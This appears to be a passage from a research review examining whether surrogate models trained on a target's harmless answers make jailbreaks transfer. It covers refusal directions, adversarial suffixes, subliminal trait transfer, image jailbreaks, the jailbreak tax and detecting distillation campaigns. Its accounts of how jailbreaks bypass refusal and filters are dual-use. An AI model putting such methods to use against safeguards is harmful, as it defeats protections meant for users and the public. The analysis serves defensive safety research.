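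Angell and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They trained each pair for only one epoch with one set of training options, and didn't try more model families or other mixtures of answers and refusals. All of their models handle only text and share the same basic design. They used a single method to make new attacks, and warn that such attacks may transfer better than others an attacker could make with full access to a surrogate. The persona-style prompts that transferred most often in the comparison of 20 models are a different type, and the researchers didn't test whether a trained surrogate could help an attacker write better ones.

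## Why would harmless answers carry information about a model's weaknesses?

Even if jailbreaks transferred better entirely because of the target's answers, and not because of the refusals or the extra fine-tuning, it would still be strange for answers about recipes and grammar to contain information useful for jailbreaking. Some of the proposed explanations also don't apply to a surrogate from a different model family.

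### One map for every prompt

A chat model uses the same weights for every prompt, harmful or not, so training that changes how a surrogate represents recipes will also change how it represents jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues think this explains their results, because the surrogate inherits the target's weaknesses as its representations move towards the target's.

They connect this to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024), which proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality, even when they train on different data, for different purposes, or on different media such as text and images. The name refers to Plato's idea that appearances reflect a single underlying reality. Photographs and captions come from the same world, so models that get good at handling either should come to treat the same things as alike. The nearest-neighbour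 measure of similarity comes from that paper.

If the hypothesis is right, surrogates should become more useful as models improve, even without distillation. Angell said in the seminar that the closer relation between similarity and transfer among his largest models was consistent with it, though that relation is based on only six models.

But models could learn similar things about the world and still refuse different requests. Any competent model will learn that bread is more like cake than like a bicycle. Developers decide where to draw the line between acceptable and forbidden requests, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that they will all draw it in the same place. It therefore gives more reason to expect that models will understand a role-play prompt in similar ways than that they will refuse the same prompts.

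Models might also share weaknesses because their developers left the same kinds of prompt out of safety training. Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit something deeper than safety training's failure to generalize to unfamiliar prompts, though in the seminar Angell described jailbreaks as exploiting a lack of generalization. Both could be true. But if gaps in safety training were the only explanation, a target's harmless answers would add little, because the surrogate would already have most of the same gaps.

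### Models that differ only in what they refuse

The objection raised at the seminar, that a model may represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, applies here too. Angell said the study had used so much data because of such cases. More data makes a correlation more certain, but it doesn't remove the counter-example. Such cases are a bigger problem for distillation than for the comparison of 20 models. If two possible targets give the same harmless answers but refuse different things, an attacker who asks only harmless questions can't tell which one they are dealing with, however many answers they collect.

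Distillation can work as Angell and colleagues suggest only if some regularity rules out such cases in practice. Among the models a surrogate could become through fine-tuning, those that match the target on harmless prompts would also have to match it on jailbreaks more often than the rest do. That may well be true of the models developers actually build, but the main evidence for it is the improvement in transfer that it is supposed to explain.

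### A direction for refusal

Work on how chat models refuse makes the counter-example more precise. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in several open models depends largely on one direction among the model's internal activations. To find it, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the vector for each prompt's last token, and subtract one average from the other:

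v = (average vector for harmful prompts) − (average vector for harmless prompts).

If a model's average activations were (1, 6) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be their difference, (0, 4), because only the second number changes. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers. Subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model start refusing harmless ones.

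Now take two harmless prompts and split the difference between their vectors into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

(distance)² = (difference along v)² + (difference at right angles to v)².

Suppose that all harmless prompts have the same component along v. The first term is then zero for every pair. Erasing that component from the model's vectors would not change any distance between harmless prompts, so their nearest neighbours would stay the same. The similarity between the original and the altered model would therefore be 1, even though the altered model would have lost most of its ability to refuse.

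Real harmless prompts vary somewhat along v, so the score would be lower than 1. Researchers could measure how much lower by erasing the refusal direction from any open model and comparing the result with the original. A score close to 1 would mean that the similarity measure almost completely misses the refusal direction, which is what an attacker most wants to know about.

### What the successful suffixes had in common

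In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used the refusal direction to study adversarial suffixes, a type of jailbreak in which an automated search finds a string to append to a request. They started from 100 harmful requests and made 10,000 suffixes on each of two small chat models, Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). For two larger, older models, Vicuna and Llama 2, they used 100 suffixes each.

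The researchers mostly tested whether a suffix made for one request also worked on the other requests, using the same model. They tested transfer between models only for Qwen and Llama 3.2.

They measured three quantities. Here, a is the vector of a request on its own, and b is its vector with the suffix added.

- Refusal connectivity is a · v, which shows how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction.
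- Suffix push is a · v − b · v, which shows how far the suffix reduces that activation.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of b − a at right angles to v, which shows how much else the suffix changes.

For example, let v be (0, 1), and suppose a suffix moves a request from (1, 6) to (4, 2). The refusal connectivity is 6, the suffix push is 6 − 2 = 4, and the orthogonal shift is 4 − 1 = 3.

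In a statistical model that combined all three quantities, suffix push had the largest effect overall. An increase of one standard deviation in suffix push, with the other quantities at their averages, was associated with about 12 times the odds of success in Qwen and about 2.4 times in Llama 3.2. A larger orthogonal shift was also associated with more success in all four models. Requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak in three of the models, but the effect in Llama 2 was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

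So these suffixes seem to work partly by suppressing the activity that leads to refusal, as Angell suspects. The orthogonal shift suggests that they also make other changes, which Ball and colleagues don't identify. The three quantities also leave much of the variation unexplained. The statistical models that used them scored between 0.07 and 0.28, where 0 means no better than ignoring them.

When Ball and colleagues tried suffixes made on Llama 3.2 against Qwen, the same quantities mattered in much the same way. Suffixes made on Qwen succeeded so rarely against Llama 3.2 that the researchers found no significant relations. Transfer was better from Llama 3.2, which they describe as the more aligned model, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

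A simple explanation for that difference is that an attack strong enough to overcome a strict model is often more than enough for a lenient one. A single similarity score for the pair can't explain it, because the score is the same in both directions. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a surrogate's strictness can affect transfer regardless of how closely it resembles the target. Strictness is also the main rival explanation for the distillation results.

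### Crowded representations

None of this explains how a surrogate could learn about the target's refusal direction from harmless answers. Superposition, which Angell mentioned, might explain it. This is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap and can interfere with one another.

Suppose a model stores three features, one of which is refusal, as directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so fully activating either of the other two features lowers the reading on the refusal direction by 0.5. A harmful request gives a reading of 1. If extra text fully activates both, the reading falls to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the model no longer refuses, even though the extra text isn't about harm or safety.

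Overlaps like these would also affect ordinary text, so harmless answers might contain traces of them. A surrogate that learned to reproduce those traces could end up with some of the same overlaps, and so some of the same weaknesses. That last step is speculation, since Angell brought up superposition to explain why suffixes work, not what surrogates learn. He also doubted that it accounted for the transfer of persona-style jailbreaks.

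### One mechanism or several

If every jailbreak worked by suppressing the same internal signal, a surrogate that handled this signal as the target does would be useful for finding all of them. Harmless answers might reveal only some of the target's weaknesses if different jailbreaks depend on different parts of the model.

The evidence for a common mechanism comes mainly from *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, in which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery weakened some classes of jailbreak using a pattern of activations taken from another class. The suffix study also suggests a common mechanism, but the two studies aren't fully independent, since Ball and Kreuter worked on both.

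Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 methods and ran them on five open models. For each model, they then trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal vector for a prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. Half the examples were successes, so random guessing would be right half the time.

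When tested on jailbreak methods they had trained on, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. The probes were often worse than guessing on the omitted method, and their average accuracy was typically below 70%. The exception was a Mistral model, which the researchers describe as not having had safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

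That may be too strong, because a probe can predict success without detecting its cause. Success rates varied widely between methods. On the Mistral model, the best method succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median was 26%. A probe could therefore do well by identifying which method a prompt used and learning how often that method succeeded. This wouldn't help it predict the success of a new method, even if all the methods worked by suppressing the same signal. A fairer test would train and test the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method, so that identifying the method didn't help.

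The evidence that jailbreaks share one mechanism has a similar weakness. Pushing a model's activations hard enough towards refusal will probably stop most jailbreaks, whatever made them work. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that effective jailbreaks make a prompt register as less harmful, which is better evidence because it concerns what the jailbreaks themselves do.

The two sets of results are compatible if different jailbreaks activate different features at first but eventually have the same effect. A persona prompt and a nonsense suffix could differ in this way, which would make a probe fail, while both weaken the model's representation of the request as harmful. A surrogate would then need to share the target's initial response to the persona or suffix as well as that later effect. Harmless answers plausibly carry more information about how a model handles role-play, which is a common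 harmless request, than about how it handles nonsense strings. But Angell and colleagues found improved transfer of nonsense suffixes, so either harmless answers reveal more than one would expect or something else in the training caused the improvement.

### Do the representations need to match?

In the explanations so far, an attack transfers because the two models are alike inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* gives a reason to doubt that this similarity is necessary, at least for attacks written in ordinary text.

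Its proof compares two networks that always give the same output. Network A turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and calculates its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. Network B transforms the vector with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

B(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = A(x).

An attacker who changes the input therefore does exactly the same damage to both networks. If the attacker can instead add a vector δ to the internal representation, network A's output changes by w · δ and network B's by w · Qδ, and these changes can be unrelated.

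If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on A, the damage to B is cos θ times the damage to A, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Half the time cos θ is negative, and the attack moves B's output in the wrong direction. In H dimensions, the typical size of cos θ is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions, B's output typically moves about 1.2% as much as A's.

Experiments with image classifiers showed the same pattern. The researchers trained ten networks of identical design on the same pictures, changing only the random seed. Attacks that altered the pictures were about as effective, or slightly less effective, on the other networks. Attacks that altered a network's internal vectors mostly failed on the others. Those on the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations hadn't diverged much by then.

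For language models, the internal attack was a series of freely adjustable vectors placed before the prompt, where word vectors would normally go. The researchers tried it on eight models from different developers, grouped by the length of their vectors. The attacks could jailbreak the model they were made on, though not reliably, and they almost never worked on another.

Attacks did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three collections of instructions and saved copies during training, giving them 13 versions including the original. Attacks made on one version consistently worked on others. When two versions received the same text, the average cosine similarity between their vectors was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models developed independently.

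Some of the independent models had very similar representations by another measure, CKA, which compares the overall pattern of relationships among prompts. A few pairs scored as high as 0.99. Like the nearest-neighbour measure, CKA ignores rotation, so two models can organize prompts in the same way and still use different coordinates. The coordinates have to match for an internal attack to transfer, but not for a jailbreak written in words.

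The distinction may also explain why earlier researchers failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that take both pictures and text. In the models studied, a component called a projector converts pictures into vectors that the language model can use, and each model's projector does this differently. An altered picture therefore behaves like an internal attack. Attacks made directly on the vectors after the projector did transfer. Text jailbreaks could transfer between the same sort of models without bypassing the projector, although a single one might work every time on one model and never on another.

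A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls geometric alignment the deciding mechanism, whereas the original called it one sufficient condition and left open whether others existed. The later abstract also says that text enters models through a shared tokenizer, the component that divides it into tokens. But models from different families don't share a tokenizer, and they often divide the same text differently. This probably matters little for a sentence of ordinary English, but it may turn a string of nonsense into a rather different input, which would be another reason for suffixes to transfer poorly.

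The proof suggests that matching representations may be a side effect of distillation. Fine-tuning trains the surrogate to give the target's outputs. If it succeeds over a wide enough range of inputs, text attacks will transfer whether or not the models' representations match. This would fit Angell and colleagues' observation that similarity levelled off early in training while transfer kept rising.

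However, the proof assumes that the two networks give the same output for every input, and a surrogate trained on harmless answers has learned to match its target only on harmless ones. Krishna and colleagues' BERT surrogates matched their targets well on real questions but much less well on strange inputs, and most jailbreaks are strange inputs. The argument explains why a surrogate that matched the target on every input would be useful to an attacker, but not why a surrogate trained on harmless answers should match it on jailbreaks.

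### Traits hidden in harmless data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap more directly. It found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In an example that Angell described, the researchers told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, began to love owls too. Angell called this very similar to his own experiment.

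The similarity may be superficial, because subliminal learning seems to depend on the teacher and student having started as the same model. A simple case shows why this would help. Suppose both models begin with the same weights, and someone then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a harmless input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J · Δ, where J lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Training the student to close the gap changes its weights by

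η (J · Δ) J,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ. The result is η (J · Δ)², which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, a small enough step never takes the student's weights further from the teacher's, and it usually brings them closer.

For example, let Δ be (1, 2), and suppose that only the second weight controls refusal. If a harmless output has sensitivities (3, 1), the gap is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. With η at 0.01, the student's weights move by (0.15, 0.05). The second weight moves towards the teacher's, so the student gains a little of the teacher's refusal behaviour from an answer about something else. Not every trait is guaranteed to transfer this way. With sensitivities (3, −1), the gap is 1 and the step is (0.03, −0.01), which brings the student closer to the teacher overall but moves the second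 weight away from the teacher's.

The argument fails if the two models started from different weights. The second weight in one model then has no particular connection to the second weight in the other, so there is no meaningful Δ. The student can still learn to give the teacher's answers, but there is no reason to expect its weights to change as the teacher's did.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a weakness passes from teacher to student in this way. The researchers used the refusal direction to weaken the refusals of a Llama 2 model and a Qwen 2.5 model, each with 7 billion parameters, by several amounts. The weakened teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned students from the same family on the answers. Control students learned from answers the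 same teachers gave before they were weakened. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model then answered. It omits the mildest weakening, which changed the teachers too little to give a reliable result.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen 2.5 teacher | Qwen 2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
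| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The researchers calculated the share of the weakness that passed to the student by dividing the student's increase by the teacher's. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. The Qwen students became less safe at every level shown. The Llama students hardly changed until the teacher was answering almost everything, and then they took on between a quarter and a third of its weakness.

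These figures show that harmless answers can carry information about refusal, at least within a model family, but not that the information is specific to refusal. Konig and colleagues didn't push the teachers' activations in a random direction for comparison, so perhaps any disturbance of that size would have produced answers that damaged the students' safety training. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, although none of Qwen's were at any setting. The results also come from a single automated judge.

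The control students trained only on harmless answers, with no refusals mixed in, and still refused nearly everything. Angell, in contrast, had said that leaving out the refusals completely destroyed his surrogate's safety training. The control students trained on much less data, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and learned from models of their own family. Any of these differences might explain why the results differed.

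Subliminal learning in this form can't easily explain why jailbreaks transferred better in the experiments by Angell and colleagues, because the two models in each of their three pairs came from different families. If it were the cause, distillation within a family should improve transfer the most, but they report no transfer results for same-family pairs.

Harmless answers might also carry information that a student can learn without sharing an origin with the target. A model whose refusals have been weakened may give fewer warnings when someone asks about medicines or kitchen knives, or agree more eagerly to any request. A student from any family could learn that tendency from the text and apply it to harmful requests. This could partly explain Konig and colleagues' results, because their harmless answers might differ in ways that a careful reader would notice. Fine-tuning a Llama student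 on the weakened Qwen model's answers would help separate the two explanations. If the Llama student also became less safe than one trained on the unweakened model's answers, the text itself would have to contain information that models with quite different weights can learn.

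## Where does the method stop working?

A surrogate from another model family can learn only what the target's answers show. Early attempts to copy ChatGPT suggest that a model can sound very much like the one it copies after learning surprisingly little from it.

### Style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models had 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, and none was already a chat assistant. The training data came mostly from conversations that people had posted online, and the largest set contained 150 million tokens.

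About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's in a blind test and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better. But on tests with known correct answers, the copies did no better than the same models before imitation training, and sometimes worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Size of model | Before imitation | Trained on general conversations | Trained on similar factual questions |
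|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, the copy with the most training data did 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself did 83% of the time when asked again. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone, which made their factual errors harder for the crowd workers to notice.

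Imitation worked much better when the training questions resembled the test questions, as the last column of the table shows. ChatGPT had generated about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of the test, and training on these closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. An attacker who asks only harmless questions doesn't have this advantage, because they deliberately avoid the kind of prompt they most want to know about.

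Parts of refusal may be closer to style than to ability, though. As the copies trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, they produced less toxic text and learned to decline requests in a similar way. An attacker might therefore get a surrogate that tends to refuse the same topics as the target without having to reproduce all of the target's knowledge.

Other weaknesses do depend on the model's ability. If a strong target can decode a cipher and a weak surrogate can't, a jailbreak written in that cipher will fail on the surrogate, and the attacker will discard it even though it might have worked on the target. A weak surrogate may also answer a disguised request that a stronger target would recognise and refuse. Training the surrogate on harmless answers, such as ones about recipes, is unlikely to correct either problem.

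These figures are from 2023 and don't show how well someone could copy a model now. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model steadily improved the copies, while adding more imitation data did not, and attackers can now start from much better open models. Angell and colleagues also started from finished chat models, which already behaved as assistants. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation may still hold. They think fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, so imitation should work less well the further the surrogate's abilities are from the target's. They tried only simple fine-tuning, and acknowledge that choosing the questions more carefully might have worked better.

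### Refusals without robustness

A student can also learn to refuse as reliably as its teacher and still be much easier to jailbreak. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found this while testing a claim by Zou and colleagues (2023) that adversarial suffixes made on one or two open models would work on many others.

Meade and colleagues made three suffixes on each of three combinations of small open models and tried them on 13 open models. They counted how many of 25 harmful requests got a harmful answer with and without the suffix. For the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, the average increase was zero.

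Those three models had gone through preference training for safety, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or another model prefer. Some models that had learned safety only from example answers were easier to jailbreak with the same suffixes, but at least one other such model, OpenChat, also resisted them.

The preference-trained models were difficult to attack even with full access. Suffixes made directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer by an average of four percentage points. Suffixes did not transfer between this model and the 7-billion-parameter version in either direction.

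In an experiment close to the method under study, the researchers took the base version of the smaller Llama 2, which had no chat training, and fine-tuned it on the chat version's answers to ordinary user conversations. Across five sets of harmful requests, this student model gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, and its teacher, the chat version, never did. But when the researchers ran the automated search on each model, suffixes began to work on the student within the first few steps, while the search took far longer on the teacher and often failed.

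This student was a good candidate to inherit its teacher's robustness, because Meta had built the teacher from the same base model, but it inherited the refusals without the robustness. An attacker therefore couldn't use it to find out which suffixes were strong enough for the teacher, since a suffix could succeed easily on the student and be far too weak for the teacher. Ball and colleagues' results fit this, since their adversarial suffixes transferred better from the stricter model to the more lenient one than in the other direction.

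The refusals that Angell and colleagues added to their training data may not have given their surrogates much resistance to suffixes, because they were refusals of plain harmful requests. Meade and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can refuse nearly all such requests and still have little resistance to a suffix. Angell and colleagues' surrogates started as finished chat models and may have kept more of their original robustness, but testing whether they still refused plain requests wouldn't show whether they had.

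Preference training does not necessarily prevent transfer, since the targets in Angell and colleagues' experiments had also had it and their measured transfer scores rose. Meade and colleagues also set a harder test, because they needed a single suffix that worked on many requests, while Angell and colleagues made a separate attack for each request. Meade and colleagues also collected only one answer per request, so they would have missed most attacks that succeed one time in ten.

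It is also unclear whether preference training itself made the difference. Comparing the base Llama 2 with its chat version holds the starting model constant, but Meta also gave the chat version much more safety training than the student received. Developers who use preference training may simply put more work into safety. To separate the two, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model with each method, using the same harmful requests and about the same amount of data.

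### Pictures that fool only one model

Some chat models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can alter a picture until the model answers a harmful request sent with it. Adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers, which gives some reason to expect that these would transfer between chat models too.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models. A picture made to attack one model always worked on that model, but did little or nothing to the others, even when two models shared the component that processes pictures or the language model that writes the answers. Single pictures made to attack eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but failed on every model outside the group.

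The researchers found transfer only between very closely related models. In one test, four models had identical starting weights and differed only in how much extra data they had trained on. A judge model scored how harmful and helpful their answers were. A picture made to attack the model with the least extra data raised that model's score to about 87.5%. The same picture raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

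Further training gradually removed the effect. The researchers made a picture that worked on a model after one epoch and tried it on later versions of the same model. After three epochs, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% for an unattacked model. A change in the order of training could prevent transfer altogether. Developers can train the connection between the picture component and the language model first, or train it together with the language model from the start. Attacks on a model trained the second way did not transfer to one trained the first way, even when all their components started with identical weights.

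Attacking several closely related models together improved transfer a great deal. An attack made on eight of them worked nearly as well on a ninth as a direct attack did, except when the ninth was the model whose connection had been trained first. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed model.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may fail to transfer because pictures give the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10^2,000,000 possible pictures of the size they used, compared with roughly 10^100 possible suffixes of a typical length. With so many options, the search may easily find a picture that exploits quirks of the models under attack. That would explain why attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one. But attacks on image classifiers also draw on an enormous number of possible pictures, and they often transfer, so this can't be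 the whole explanation.

The account in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* fits better. In this account, an altered picture acts much like a direct change to the language model's internal vectors, and two models rarely use the same coordinates for those vectors. If that is right, distillation from harmless text probably won't help much with image jailbreaks, because it trains the surrogate to write similar answers but not to convert pictures into the same vectors as the target. This remains a prediction, since none of Schaeffer and colleagues' models had trained on the answers of the model under attack.

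Common ancestry also matters for text. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes small classifiers built to predict which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of an open model. The researchers trained them on the original model's internal activations, using results from several fine-tuned versions, and tested them on a version they had left out. For versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. How good that is depends on how many of the jailbreaks worked, because if 70% did, always predicting success would be right 70% of the time.

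If a company builds its product by fine-tuning a public model, an attacker already has a model similar to the target and may gain little from distillation. In the experiments by Angell and colleagues, distillation within a family barely changed how similar the two models were. If a developer trains its own model from scratch and keeps the weights private, the attacker has no such model to start from. Sharing a family name doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer. They failed to transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, which came from the same developer but were not fine-tuned from one another.

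### What harmless answers leave out

*Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks made with a surrogate trained on harmless answers had high success rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model.

That result may not carry over to newer models. Meade and colleagues reproduced earlier findings that suffixes made on open models transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. One of the open models was Vicuna, which its developers had trained to imitate ChatGPT. Distillation could therefore have accidentally helped the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, or GPT-3.5 Turbo could have been easier to jailbreak than GPT-4.

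Meade and colleagues avoided drawing firm conclusions from either commercial model, because outsiders don't know what the system contains besides the model. OpenAI could have patched the models against known suffixes, or used filters and hidden instructions that changed the results. A low success rate might then be due to a filter, even if the surrogate had predicted the model's own behaviour perfectly.

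Hidden instructions are usually in a system prompt, text that the provider places before the user's conversation. A system prompt can change what a model refuses without changing its weights. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used one to make the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refuse more than 99% of maths questions. Nothing in that model's answers about recipes and grammar would train a surrogate to refuse maths. A system prompt can also make harmless answers shorter or more formal, for example, and a surrogate would learn those effects. But the instructions that matter most to an attacker may not affect the answers the attacker collects.

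If an external filter never blocks a harmless prompt or alters a harmless answer, the attacker collects the same training data with or without it. The attacker can then use the surrogate to find prompts that get past the model, but not to tell which of those would also get past the filter. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed against the model and the filter misses 10% of attacks. If the two are independent, only 3% get past both. They may well not be independent, because heavily disguising a request could help it get past the filter as well as the model, or the odd wording could make it easier for the filter to catch.

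Angell and colleagues similarly argue from their own results that strengthening a model's safety training can't fix its vulnerability to distillation. They recommend safeguards outside the model, which a provider can inspect and update separately. Their experiments support the argument more directly than the recommendation, since they didn't test their attacks against any external safeguard.

Hidden reasoning creates a different problem for a surrogate. Some newer models write out a series of steps before they answer, and the provider may show the user only the answer. In those steps, a model might work out that a fictional scene hides a harmful request. The surrogate's training data would include the model's answer to a question about bread, but not the steps it used to decide that the question was acceptable. The surrogate might still learn to make the same decisions without the steps,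 or it might learn a cruder rule that agrees with the target only on ordinary questions. Angell and colleagues' results can't show which is more likely, because all 20 models in their comparison, including those in the training experiments, were open models that answer without such a reasoning stage.

A provider can also replace the target after the attacker has collected its answers, leaving the surrogate a copy of an old model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, two more epochs of training made an image jailbreak nearly useless, but small updates may do less to other attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that even attacks on a language model's internal vectors can transfer between models whose representations are closely aligned. A small update may leave the new version closely aligned with the old one. A jailbreak in ordinary words depends less on that alignment, so it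 might survive at least as well, unless the update was meant to stop it.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

An attack can transfer, get past every filter and still produce a poor answer. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. It also affects jailbreaks made without a surrogate, but it matters here because a transfer rate can make an attack seem more useful than it is.

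Measuring the loss is difficult, because judging whether instructions for something dangerous are correct takes expertise. Nikolić and colleagues avoided the problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. If a model normally gets a share B of the questions right, and a share J of its jailbroken answers are right, then

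jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

J includes only cases in which the jailbreak got an answer in the required format, so refusals don't count as mistakes. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and 60% of its jailbroken answers are right, the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%.

The researchers tested eight types of jailbreak. The largest tax, or share of normal accuracy lost, was 92%, on maths. In the test with the system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally answered 93.9% of school maths problems correctly. A jailbreak that uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly had a tax of 91%, so only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were right. Other methods, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the safety measures themselves had not damaged its ability to do maths.

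Training a model to refuse maths is artificial, so the researchers also tested a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using its own safety training. They reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the calculations, and the model refused most of them. Two of the jailbreaks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. To check that the odd wording wasn't the cause, they compared these answers with answers to similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

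The size of the tax had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded. It also didn't consistently fall as models got larger or rise as the maths got harder. Nikolić and colleagues also mention AgentHarm, an earlier test on multi-step tasks in which models lost little ability after a jailbreak. AgentHarm used only one type of jailbreak, so the results don't conflict.

In the maths experiments, adversarial suffixes had a much lower tax than some rewriting methods with similar success rates. The new attacks that Angell and colleagues made on their surrogates were also suffixes, so the answers might have been reasonably good when those attacks worked. But the tax could be different for harmful requests, or for a suffix made on another model. Researchers could find out by teaching a target to refuse maths, training a surrogate on its other answers, and measuring the accuracy of the answers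 that transferred attacks produce.

Angell and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. It should give obviously useless answers a low score, but it is more likely to miss a serious mistake in a fluent answer. When Gudibande and colleagues tested copies of ChatGPT, GPT-4 rated them much as crowd workers did, apparently because it too gave credit for style. If the much smaller GPT-4o-mini has the same weakness, some of the jailbreaks it scored as successes will have produced instructions that don't work.

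## What can the provider of a model do about it?

A provider can interfere with the attack while the attacker is collecting answers, while the surrogate is being trained on them, or when the finished jailbreak reaches the target. Interfering early would be best, because an attacker without a useful surrogate has no model on which to search for jailbreaks, but at that stage the attacker has done nothing that looks harmful.

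### Spotting someone who asks only harmless questions

A content filter won't catch harmless questions, but a provider can look for patterns across many of them. Some early attacks had distinctive patterns, because few ordinary customers would send altered copies of the same few digits, as Papernot and colleagues did, or random words, as Krishna and colleagues did. The instructions that Angell and colleagues used look much more like normal use, so a provider would have to rely on how many questions arrive, how similar they are and who sends them.

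*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes this kind of monitoring. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations, and the announcement doesn't include account records that would let outsiders check them.

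According to Anthropic, a single prompt, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, could look innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, were a warning sign. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

A provider has to work out which accounts belong together to detect a campaign like this. Counting each account's questions wouldn't have been enough, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

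It is unclear whether the same monitoring would detect someone training a surrogate to find jailbreaks. The smallest of the three campaigns involved more than 150,000 exchanges, about three times the 52,000 that Angell and colleagues used for each surrogate. The campaigns also concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding and reasoning, while the Alpaca instructions cover many everyday tasks. But Alpaca is public, so a provider could check whether an account was sending its instructions. Anthropic describes the campaigns as attempts to copy Claude's abilities, so they aren't evidence that anyone has used harmless answers to prepare jailbreaks.

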